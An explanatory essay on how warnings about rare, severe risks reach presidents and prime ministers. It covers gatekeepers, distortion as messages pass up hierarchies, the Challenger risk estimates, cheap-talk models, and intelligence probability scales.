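# How technical warnings reach leaders through advisory staff and gatekeepers

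## The people between an expert and a leader

Presidents and prime ministers are responsible for dangers they cannot judge for themselves, such as epidemics, reactor accidents, solar storms and failures of advanced AI systems. The specialists who study those dangers work in universities, agencies and companies, and few of them speak to a head of government. Their knowledge reaches leaders through other people, in papers and meetings, and each person influences what the next one hears. This matters most for low-probability, high-severity risks, which are unlikely in any one year but would cause very great harm. A leader may have to decide about such a risk once in a term or not at all, and will know little about it beyond what staff have passed on.

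A warning is a message that a harm may happen, sent to someone who could prevent or reduce it. For example, an engineer might write to an energy minister that a dam's spillway could fail in an extreme flood and drown the town below. The engineer's journal article on spillways is not a warning in this sense, however alarming, because the engineer has not addressed it to anyone who could lower the reservoir. A gatekeeper is anyone who decides whether, when and in what form a message reaches a leader, such as the private secretary who opens the engineer's letter and decides whether to put it in the minister's papers that night.

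Filtering means passing on only part of a warning, as when the private secretary tells the minister that the spillway needs repair but does not mention the town. Reframing means passing on a warning with its meaning changed, for example by altering the stated cause, urgency or likelihood, as when the private secretary tells the minister that the dam's engineers want a bigger maintenance budget. Dropping means not passing on the warning at all, as when the private secretary thanks the engineer and files the letter.

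None of these words implies bad faith. Every summary filters, and a private secretary who has seen forty letters about spillways may have good reason to file the next one. Engineers can easily notice when a warning is dropped, because nothing happens. Reframing is harder to notice, because the engineer may get a courteous reply and even some money, and may not learn for months that the minister never heard about the town.

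Warnings start both inside and outside government, and where an expert works largely determines who the gatekeepers will be. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), an account of research led by the political scientist Christoph Meyer, counts diplomats, desk officers and intelligence analysts as insiders, and foreign correspondents and the staff of non-governmental organisations as outsiders.

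### From a scientist to a prime minister

A British virologist who fears that a new strain will spread widely usually takes the concern to an expert committee first. In a national crisis, that may be the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) or one of the groups that advise it. The members debate the evidence and settle on a text they can all accept. That text tends to cover the conclusions more fully than the doubts behind them, and organisation theorists call this loss uncertainty absorption.

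The committee's paper goes to a chief scientific adviser, the senior official who brings scientific advice to ministers. The adviser has to condense it into something a minister with no scientific training can use, perhaps a page or a few minutes of talk at a meeting, and chooses which finding comes first. If the danger falls to a single department, the warning also goes through the secretary of state who runs that department. In Civil Service World's *'Spads were often a problem to be overcome'*, the former permanent secretary Dame Una O'Brien said secretaries of state are "very determined to control the flow of information" between their departments and the prime minister's office at No.10 Downing Street. She thought they were probably right, because parallel conversations become confusing.

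Most papers reach the prime minister in the red box, the case of reading that staff send up every evening and weekend. According to *Becoming Prime Minister* (Haddon, 2019), a guide from the London think tank the Institute for Government, the private office, a small team of civil servants, usually manages the box. Private secretaries and the chief of staff decide what goes in, can limit the length of submissions, and send back any that are too long or need more work. Each minister also has a private office, which co-ordinates and summarises papers and controls the daily flow into that minister's box (Institute for Government, 2023). A paper that goes up through a department therefore passes through two private offices, one in the department and one at No.10.

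The number of gatekeepers at this last stage depends on the prime minister. Every prime minister since 1997 has had a politically appointed chief of staff as well as a principal private secretary, who is a civil servant. Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary quoted in the Institute for Government's *No.10 Downing Street*, found it unclear which of the two was in charge there. Haddon writes that early in Theresa May's premiership, her two chiefs of staff, Nick Timothy and Fiona Hill, each went over every issue before May went through it again in detail, which held up the rest of government. Ministers seldom get past these gatekeepers in person. Nick Hurd, a minister of state in several departments between 2017 and 2019, could count his direct dealings with prime ministers "on the fingers of one hand", according to the Institute for Government's advice on working with No.10.

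### From an analyst to a president

A US intelligence analyst who sees signs of, say, an accident at a foreign weapons laboratory writes a short item and hopes to get it into the President's Daily Brief, the classified digest that intelligence agencies prepare each day for the president. Colleagues and managers review the draft first. The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President’s Daily Brief*, one author's advice to people who write for clients, urges writers not to take the changes personally and to leave room in the text for disagreement, because the finished item is the organisation's analysis, not theirs.

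The editors then decide whether to include the item in the brief. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a study for the CIA, reconstructs their working day around 1995. The staff met early in the morning, a full day before delivery, and the returning briefers told them what the president's senior colleagues had asked about. The staff considered those interests along with new material from secret sources and the subjects that four newspapers seemed likely to make prominent. They asked offices for contributions until late afternoon. By 8 p.m. they had a draft ready for two of the CIA's most senior officials, who might read it at home by secure fax. Editing continued overnight until the brief was ready at 5:30 a.m.

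On the morning an item is presented, its author briefs the briefers, and one of them takes it to the president. CIA's *A Day in the Life of a PDB Briefer* calls briefers the "day-to-day voice" of the intelligence agencies with top decision-makers and says they usually serve one or two years. So the person who answers the president's questions about the laboratory may have learned about it a few hours earlier. Senior advisers can also screen items after the briefers receive them. Under George H.W. Bush, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and his deputy, Robert Gates, questioned the briefers and often disputed the items before the president saw them.

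Agency review has changed since Treverton wrote. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that her office would take over from the CIA in assembling the brief, as The Cipher Brief's *The President’s Daily Brief* reported. Two officials interviewed for *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) said the CIA has also stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, an analytical group in the director's office. As a result, fewer reports combine the agencies' views, so an analyst's warning has fewer chances to reach leaders with several agencies' backing.

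### From an outside expert to a leader

An expert with no government post, such as a university chemist, has no committee or agency to write for. The chemist needs an aide, perhaps a special adviser in London or a member of the policy staff in Washington, who will agree to meet and decide whether to use some of their own influence to raise the matter. The aide then writes a memo in their own words, which limits the warning to what they understood.

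In the White House, the memo goes to the staff secretary. Tenpas and Hult (2024), in *The Office of the Staff Secretary*, call this official the "last substantive control point before papers reach the Oval Office". The staff secretary sends the memo to the offices with a stake in it and decides whether it goes to the president. Jerry Jones, who held the post under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, said the job was "to kill ideas". He would send a Treasury proposal to the Commerce Department, its "natural enemy", to see whether Commerce could find a flaw in it. Proposals that survived went forward, and when two offices openly disagreed, the president got both sides.

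The chief of staff's office applies another test. Andrew Card, a deputy chief of staff under George H.W. Bush, told an interviewer for the White House Transition Project's *Office of the Chief of Staff* (2024) that the staff secretary read for consistency of policy and language, while Card asked, "Is this something the president has to have today?" Leon Panetta, Bill Clinton's chief of staff, settled many questions without the president and told him about the important ones afterwards. So a chief of staff can decide how to respond to a warning, and the chemist may think the president made the decision.

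An expert who knows a friend of the president may try to bypass the staff, which White House staff call an end run. Smithsonian Magazine's *How White House Chiefs of Staff Help Govern* recounts that H.R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, forbade colleagues to permit end runs. The White House Transition Project defends the rule, arguing that end runs upset the balance of advice, but concedes that staff who frame a decision and describe the options may be tempted to push their own interests.

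### Why leaders need gatekeepers

Leaders have little time for any one subject. According to Haddon, Margaret Thatcher received up to three boxes of papers every evening and four at weekends, and David Cameron started at 5:45 a.m. and spent two hours on his box. Treverton puts US presidents' daily intelligence briefing at half an hour. Under George W. Bush, the brief ran to about a dozen pages, split into roughly six to twelve articles of one or two pages each. If he read them all in half an hour, each got between two and a half and five minutes.

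Presidents do not always read all of their daily briefs. Clinton stopped taking the spoken briefing for a time and read the document when his schedule allowed. In 1970 the analyst Andrew Marshall told Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, of a "widely shared suspicion" that President Nixon never read the brief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)*.

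Jones compared the early weeks of handling the constant flow of paper to drinking from a fire hose. In 1961 the Kennedy White House was receiving so many overlapping intelligence publications that the president's military aide, Chester Clifton, asked the CIA for a single one with everything "worth the president's attention". The agency produced the forerunner of the Daily Brief. Much of the material does not merit the president's attention. David Priess, who researched the old briefs for a book, said at a Brookings (2016) event that the shortest was a single page, and supposed that its editors had found nothing else that day that deserved the president's time.

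President Ford began by giving senior staff open access to him but soon replaced this with a structured system under Donald Rumsfeld. Jimmy Carter tried to do without a chief of staff but eventually appointed Hamilton Jordan. Their experience suggests that a leader who dismisses the gatekeepers mostly ends up doing their sorting, and does it badly for lack of time.

### Why rare, severe risks fare badly

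Card's question, whether the president has to have a paper today, is sensible for a trade dispute, but for a danger that could come at any time in the next century the answer is almost always no. A harm with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year has about a 4 per cent chance of arriving during a four-year term and about a 40 per cent chance over fifty years, so waiting is a reasonable risk for any one administration but not for the country. Editors who judge urgency partly by the morning newspapers will not find the subject there either.

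Scowcroft, as quoted by Treverton, sorted intelligence into facts, interpretations of facts, and predictions, and observed that decision-makers have less confidence in each than in the one before. Leaders take the number of an adversary's missiles more or less on trust, but they often treat a prediction as one opinion among others. A warning about something that has not happened in living memory is nearly all prediction, however good the physics or biology behind it.

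Warnings about rare dangers also lack advocates. Haddon writes that ministers, departments and other parts of No.10 all lobby to get their issues into the prime minister's box. The future victims of a flood or an epidemic do not know who they are, so they do not lobby, but the department or industry that would pay for precautions knows exactly what it stands to lose. Under a system like Jones's, such a warning faces opposition from the start and may have no one to argue for it.

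The last difficulty is that White House staff cannot check technical evidence such as a fault-tree calculation or a mutation rate. They can check whether a memo has had legal review, contradicts last week's speech or sets out the options fairly, and they can judge the messenger. In Meyer's research, the relationship between source and recipient is one of the few factors that decide whether a warning persuades. An expert whom nobody in the White House knows is therefore at a serious disadvantage, and being right is not enough to overcome it.

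Some rare dangers do reach leaders. Every new British prime minister receives a briefing on nuclear weapons release among the first papers of the job, and appoints deputies to decide how to respond to a nuclear strike if the prime minister cannot. Nuclear attack is among the least likely and most severe risks, but officials do not have to argue for putting it in the prime minister's papers ahead of that day's other business, because the briefing is already part of the routine for a change of prime minister.

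### False alarms and misses

Gatekeepers can make two kinds of error. They can pass on a false alarm, a warning of a harm that does not come, or they can contribute to a miss, a harm that comes without the leader being warned. A miss includes cases where an expert gave a warning but a gatekeeper dropped it.

A filter that lets through fewer false alarms tends to miss more real dangers, and vice versa. Suppose a leader's office receives a thousand warnings a year, two of which concern harms that will really happen. A strict private secretary passes on the ten most convincing, which include one of the two real warnings and nine false alarms. A more lenient colleague passes on two hundred, which include both real warnings and 198 false alarms. At five minutes each, those two hundred warnings would take nearly seventeen hours, enough to fill a daily half-hour slot in a president's schedule for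 more than a month. Reducing both errors at once requires more evidence or more skill in judging each message, and private offices seldom have the time and expertise for that.

Low-probability risks make the count harder to interpret. If an expert correctly says that a harm has a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring this year, the warning will still be a false alarm ninety-nine times in a hundred by the definition above. In those cases, the gatekeeper who let the warning through sees that it took up a leader's time and nothing happened. A briefer on a two-year tour has about a 2 per cent chance of being in the post when such a harm occurs, so nearly all briefers will have only false alarms to learn from.

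## Why a warning changes as it is passed up

By the time a private secretary or an editor weighs a warning against the chance of a false alarm, several people have usually shortened and reworded it, generally in good faith. Small changes at each step can leave the people at the top of an organisation believing something very different from those at the bottom. NASA learned this after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

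Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th mission. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 per cent by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. NASA flew 135 missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

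Feynman could not tell why the managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk was so low. They may have wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the shuttle, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they and the engineers talked so little. His appendix compares the two groups' opinions and does not follow one estimate on its way up, so it is better evidence that a gap existed than of how it opened. No single person need have caused a thousandfold gap, since five levels of management that each divided the estimate by four would be enough to produce it.

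### Conclusions without their evidence

James March and Herbert Simon coined the term uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958) for what happens when people pass on their conclusions without the evidence behind them. Anyone who passes on a warning can leave out the doubts, not only an expert committee. Suppose a dam engineer has forty years of river readings and two flood models, one giving a 1 in 50 chance of spillway failure each year and the other 1 in 500. The engineer explains this to a section head, who has to put a single figure in a table and writes 1 in 200. The director reads the table and tells the minister that the risk is low.

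Nobody in this chain has lied, but if the two models are equally credible, their estimates average about 1 in 90, so the section head has already more than halved the reported risk. The minister cannot tell this from the word "low". March and Simon observed that someone who receives only a conclusion can do little to check it and has to trust the source. They expected people to absorb uncertainty closer to the source when the evidence is complex and the organisation lacks words for it. Technical warnings fit that description, so a section head the leader will never meet may make the most consequential simplification.

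Gatekeepers have to shorten warnings because a leader can read only so much. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* quotes a rule from Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that the longer the average message sent to an official, the fewer people the official can hear from. A director who starts accepting two pages instead of one will hear from about half as many people.

Plain language can also mislead. In an Econlib article on "information leakage", an economist recalls describing a Massachusetts blizzard to students in Louisiana as a "hurricane with snow". The phrase conveyed how serious the storm was, but it would have misinformed anyone who took it literally. Someone who repeats a metaphor to a third person may not know which parts of it the expert meant.

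### Losses from level to level

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had worked in the US Foreign Service, called the garbling of messages inside government "whispering down the lane". In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), he argued that error "would increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message (quoted in an Econlib article). His argument would hold even if every official were honest and careful.

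Anthony Downs, an economist who advised the RAND Corporation, also considered officials' motives. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials inevitably distort what they pass up, and that in many common conditions the distortions accumulate instead of cancelling out. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs sorted officials by motive. Climbers seek power, income and prestige, and might leave the spillway out of a report because the dam is the director's proudest project. Conservers want security and convenience, and might leave it out because it would bring an inquiry. Zealots are loyal to a narrow cause, and if that cause were dam safety, they might make the warning sound worse than the engineer did. Downs deduced his theory from assumptions about self-interest and offered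 it as hypotheses, without measurements.

Modest losses at each level compound quickly. If each level passes on 80 per cent of what it receives, about 33 per cent of a message survives five levels. Real chains can be longer. Light (2017), in *People on People on People*, counted nine formal layers above nurses in US veterans' hospitals in 2002 and twelve above air traffic controllers. When he included informal gatekeepers such as chiefs of staff, both groups had nineteen. At 80 per cent a level, 13 per cent of a message would survive nine layers, 7 per cent would survive twelve, and only about 1.4 per cent would survive nineteen.

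These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not describe any actual agency. No one has shown that officials lose a constant fifth, and urgent messages often skip layers. Which part gets lost also matters. A minister can act better on a third of the engineer's report that mentions the town below the dam than on 90 per cent of it that leaves the town out.

Downs thought top officials need duplicate channels and ways round the middle levels, even though these look wasteful, to check for distortion in the official channel. A second channel also makes a warning more likely to arrive at all. If two independent channels each have a 33 per cent chance of delivering it, both fail about 45 per cent of the time (0.67 × 0.67), so at least one succeeds about 55 per cent of the time.

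That sum assumes the channels are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Channels in government often share a gatekeeper, which makes that assumption false. If a route has four levels that each pass on a warning 95 per cent of the time, followed by a chief of staff who passes on 40 per cent, the warning again has about a 33 per cent chance of getting through. Adding a second route with four different people at the same 95 per cent, but the same chief of staff, raises the chance only to 39 per cent. Two routes can also fail together because everyone on both has read the same reassuring report. A second channel also lets through more false alarms as well as more real warnings, so it involves the same trade-off that private offices face.

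### Reluctance to carry bad news

People dislike delivering bad news even when they have nothing to lose by it. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, earlier results were hard to interpret because participants were also managing the impression they made. Rosen and Tesser therefore tried to rule out other explanations, including how the recipient had treated the messenger in the past, any current or expected working relationship between them, and obvious rewards or punishments for telling.

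In one experiment, participants had to pass on a telephone message asking another student to ring home about some very good or very bad news. Participants generally mentioned the call in both cases, but they were much readier to say what kind of news it was when it was good. So recipients of bad news tended to be told to ring home without being told that the news was bad. A minister whose staff say "there's a letter about the dam you might want to look at" is in much the same position.

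Later work suggests that people are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they don't face the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which postcards carrying good or bad news for the addressee were "lost" on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders sent on more of the cards with good news, but only when the message was important, and this pattern appeared in every city except Madrid. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, compared face-to-face contact, text messages and email. Reluctance was greatest for bad news and did not differ by channel. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern for appearances.

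If that explanation is right, letting officials email their warnings will not make the warnings much blunter. The postcard result is more worrying, because it suggests that people hold back most when the news matters most. But these experiments involved strangers passing on personal news. A safety engineer has a professional duty to report a cracked spillway, and that duty may overcome the reluctance that stops a passer-by from posting a card.

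### Telling superiors what they expect

Subordinates also have their own reasons to agree with the boss, and Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how an employer can create those reasons while trying to encourage hard work. A boss wants an estimate of some quantity, such as the yearly chance that a dam will fail, and an employee can estimate it better by working harder. The boss cannot see the effort and may never learn the true figure. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains, the boss then has to base the reward on how close the employee's estimate is to the boss's own rough one.

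Judging employees by how closely their estimates match the boss's encourages hard work as long as they don't know what the boss thinks. Harder work brings an employee's estimate nearer the truth and, because the boss's estimate is also somewhere near the truth, on average nearer the boss's. A hint of the boss's view changes what the employee should report. Suppose an official's own analysis gives a 1 in 100 chance of failure, and a colleague mentions that the director thinks it is 1 in 1,000. To match the director, the official should now report something in between, closer to 1 in 1,000 the more reliable the colleague is. If the official knew the director's view exactly, the best report would repeat it, and the director would learn nothing from the analysis.

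Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. He also expected the desire to conform to lead to more centralised decisions. His assumption that no one will ever check is very nearly true of rare risks. A weather forecaster who shades the forecast to please an editor is found out the next day, but an official who reports a dam's risk of failure as 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 will probably retire before the dam's record can show the error. Tullock thought government was especially prone to conformity because it has no profits or losses by which to judge performance, so supervisors promote people on the basis of flattery, seniority and popularity.

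### The adviser who leans towards alarm

The distortions described so far come from people who want to avoid trouble. Other advisers care about a danger and want the leader to do somewhat more about it than the leader would choose to. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such an adviser can convey. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the adviser gives up nothing by making a claim and the leader cannot check it.

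A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the model with an adviser and a president. The severity of a danger, t, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. The president wants the response, y, to equal t, and loses (y − t)². The adviser wants a slightly stronger response, t + b, and loses (y − t − b)². The president knows the adviser's bias, b.

An adviser who wants a stronger response than the president does will not keep reporting exact figures honestly. If the president believed every figure, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 who saw a danger of 0.60 would report 0.65 and get the response they preferred. The president would soon realise this and stop taking the figures at face value. Rough grades, such as "low" or "high", can survive because exaggerating by a whole grade would produce a far stronger response than even the adviser wants.

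The president responds to each grade at its midpoint, which is the best guess available. An adviser whose information falls exactly on the boundary between two grades must be indifferent between them, so the adviser's preferred response, the boundary plus the bias b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each grade must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 when the bias is 0.05. If there are three grades and the lowest has width w, then w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.13 and the boundaries fall near 0.13 and 0.47. With four grades, the lowest would need a negative width, so three is the maximum.

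| Adviser's bias towards alarm | Most grades the adviser can convey | Range of the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1, so the message tells the leader nothing |

An adviser with a bias of 0.05 can therefore convey the difference between small and moderate dangers quite well, but can send only one message for any danger above 0.47. The president responds at 0.73 whether the danger is 0.5 or 1. This is a serious problem for an adviser warning about a catastrophe, because the same message would be sent for a danger half as bad.

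Even so, rough grades cut the president's average loss by about four-fifths compared with hearing nothing. The adviser loses more from the president's mistrust than they could ever have gained from the bias. With three grades, the adviser's average loss is about seven times what it would be if the president knew the truth and acted on it.

Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, considers the opposite case, in which the adviser wants a weaker response than the leader does. For a bias of 0.05, his formula gives boundaries between grades of about 0.53 and 0.87, so the narrowest grade is now at the severe end. A leader will therefore learn more about an extreme danger from an adviser known for calm than from one known for alarm, even if both know the same facts and have biases of the same size.

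Most possible dangers are small, whereas the model treats all values of t as equally likely. Leaders are often unsure of an adviser's bias, which the model assumes they know. They can also ask to see evidence or remember how last year's warning turned out, which lets an adviser convey more than cheap talk allows. The model also permits an outcome, called babbling, in which the leader ignores every message and the adviser, knowing this, says nothing useful. An adviser whom the leader has stopped listening to may be stuck in this outcome however good the next warning is.

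Adding intermediaries may not improve communication. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains in which each person who relays a message also wants to influence the final decision. If no one in the chain randomises their messages, intermediaries cannot improve on direct communication, and their order makes no difference. If people do randomise, intermediaries can help and their order can matter. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that accidental garbling can also make a channel more informative. If serious warnings are sometimes mistakenly relayed as minor, the leader will respond a little more strongly to minor ones, and an adviser who leans towards alarm has less reason to exaggerate.

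### Why some chains amplify

Outside hierarchies, warnings often become stronger as people pass them on. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier tested this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015). The first person in each chain of ten read about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from chain to chain. Participants conveyed their sense of the danger more faithfully than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already thought. In the researchers' computer simulations, small initial leanings grew more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

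Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills found a more one-sided result in *Bad News Has Wings* (2018). They gave the first person in each chain of eight a balanced text about either nuclear power, which many people dread, or food additives, which most do not. Each person then wrote a message for the next. Messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, and the increase was larger for nuclear power. Showing the original text again to someone late in the chain did not undo the effect. Participants who knew more about the subject were less susceptible.

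Strangers talking about triclosan exaggerated its danger, while NASA's managers estimated a risk a thousand times lower than their engineers did. Part of the reason for this difference is probably that a manager who passes on a warning often has to find money for precautions, delay a project and give a superior bad news. Nobody in these experiments had to do any of this, and nobody had a supervisor who would remember who had raised the alarm.

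The other part may be that the two settings share a mechanism but differ in people's starting beliefs. Moussaïd and colleagues found that people fitted messages to their preconceptions. Laypeople tend to start out uneasy about chemicals and reactors, so their messages become more alarming as they are passed on. Managers who have seen twenty-four successful launches start out confident, so theirs become more reassuring. Downs similarly wrote that reports reaching the top reflect the preconceptions of the people there. This explanation also implies that an agency that exists to fight a particular danger, and whose budget grows with public fear of it, might amplify warnings as reliably as NASA softened them. Neither experiment included ranks, careers or budgets, so the comparison remains an inference. But it does mean that a leader cannot correct for distortion by assuming things are always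 worse than staff admit.

### What advisers told presidents

Archives offer a more direct view of the last step, where advisers speak to the leader. Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) analysed several thousand declassified documents from US deliberations during Cold War crises. State Department officials focused more on political questions, such as an adversary's intentions, while Defense Department officials focused more on military ones, such as the balance of forces. Intentions are harder to know than troop numbers, and the diplomats expressed more uncertainty. A president's sense of how much was unknown therefore depended partly on which department was speaking. A technical warning may likewise reach the leader with fewer stated doubts if it goes up through a defence ministry rather than a science ministry.

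Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Schub then asked whether advisers' dispositions mattered too. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024) covers 2,685 deliberations between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish, or ready to favour force, each of 1,134 officials was. Hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views. If leaders fully discounted known biases, as the president in the cheap-talk model does, a more hawkish group of advisers should have made less difference. This strengthens the case for having advisers argue opposing positions in front of the leader, although presidents who already intended to fight may have invited more hawks.

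Advisers can also limit what a leader learns by not gathering information. *Advice and Competence* (2025) starts from the observation that civil servants often prefer the status quo. In one of its examples, a leader presses an intelligence chief to locate a target, but the chief may prefer not to gather the information, even at the risk of angering the leader. An adviser who never commissions a study has no findings to distort, and the warning it would have produced will not appear in any archive of advice.

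## Stating a small chance of a very large harm

Experts have to say in a warning how likely the harm is, and readers can misunderstand them even if nobody changes the wording on the way up. In a March 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia that year, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent described what happened next in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

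A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the estimators had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow members of the Board of National Estimates, who had approved the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, so the board hadn't agreed on whether an attack was likely. No attack came, but that doesn't settle who was right, since even the highest estimate left a one-in-five chance of no attack.

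Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such words fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then decided that the evidence could not support distinctions that fine. Their final chart had five bands, from "almost certain" (about 93 per cent) to "almost certainly not" (about 7 per cent). They also ruled that nobody should add an adjective to "possible". Kent wanted to keep that word for important events whose odds no one could estimate, so that readers would know to plan for them.

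Kent noticed that a chart matching words to odds would not solve the problem for severe dangers. On his scale, a 30 per cent chance was "improbable", but a 30 per cent chance of something important matters a great deal, and the word would sound far more dismissive than the writer intended. In another of his examples, saying that Castro was "unlikely" to shoot down a U-2 spy plane meant that there was about a one-in-four chance that Castro would try. Kent advised using a few more words in such cases.

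Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", argued against fixed definitions, saying that they gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted that they had a point about readers. He also knew that caveats get lost. When his office once had to guess how a foreign country might divide its nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built, staff printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the text.

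### Official probability scales

US and British intelligence agencies now use scales much like Kent's, with seven bands instead of five. The American scale comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

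| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
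| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

According to the British guidance, analysts express probability in words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent could look too precise. Under separate standards from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), analysts are to explain the meaning of any probability wording from outside the Yardstick.

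The American and British scales differ in ways that could mislead an ally. An American analyst may call a 42 per cent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". The British ranges also leave gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 7 per cent has to round it up or down.

Neither scale suits rare disasters. A British analyst would use "remote chance" for both a 1 in 25 danger and a 1 in 10,000 danger, although the first is 400 times as likely. The American scale has no term for anything below 1 per cent. These ranges work well enough for the usual intelligence questions, such as whether a government will fall or an army will attack. But they give a dam engineer or a virologist only one phrase for nearly all the dangers that a leader most needs help to judge.

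The American directive partly makes up for this elsewhere. It tells analysts to assess alternatives to their main judgement, particularly when an unlikely event could have a large effect, and to identify signs that would make an alternative more or less likely. It also tells them not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst who follows these rules can describe an unlikely danger at some length, but editors decide how much of that description goes into a page for the president.

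### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and confidence is how good the grounds for the estimate are. A gambler might give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads after watching it land ten thousand times, and give either side a 50 per cent chance in a match between two unfamiliar boxers. The gambler should be far more confident about the coin, and one good piece of information about either boxer could change the second estimate a lot.

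In Britain, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. In a supporting statement, they should explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, traces this rule to 2013, when senior readers complained of confusion. The deputy director responsible for integrating the agencies' work ordered separate statements of confidence and likelihood in the President's Daily Brief and National Intelligence Council products.

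The paper, which uses information up to April 2019, describes agencies still arguing about what confidence meant after years of new guidance, and writers who seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It uses two imaginary countries to show how probability and confidence are linked. An analyst can sensibly say, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty.

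It makes sense to have low confidence in an estimate of a small probability, and this is normal for rare disasters. The uncertainty should often make a leader more worried, because an estimate of 1 per cent can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by much more. Suppose three equally credible models of a dam give yearly chances of failure of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The middle figure is 1 per cent, but the average is 3.7 per cent.

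A minister who reads that experts have "low confidence" in a warning may take this to mean that the harm is less likely. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments, one with 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and one with 624. Both analysts and laypeople confused probability with confidence. A confidence term should affect how wide a range people have in mind around an estimate, but it had more effect on the estimate itself.

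### Testing words against numbers

People often ignore official definitions even when they can look them up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had meant. Without any guide, the answers overlapped with the ranges in the American directive by 32 per cent on average. Putting the range in brackets after the phrase raised the overlap to 66 per cent, but a link to the table or a note that appeared under the cursor helped little. People strayed furthest from the official meaning with "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely", both terms that writers need for rare dangers.

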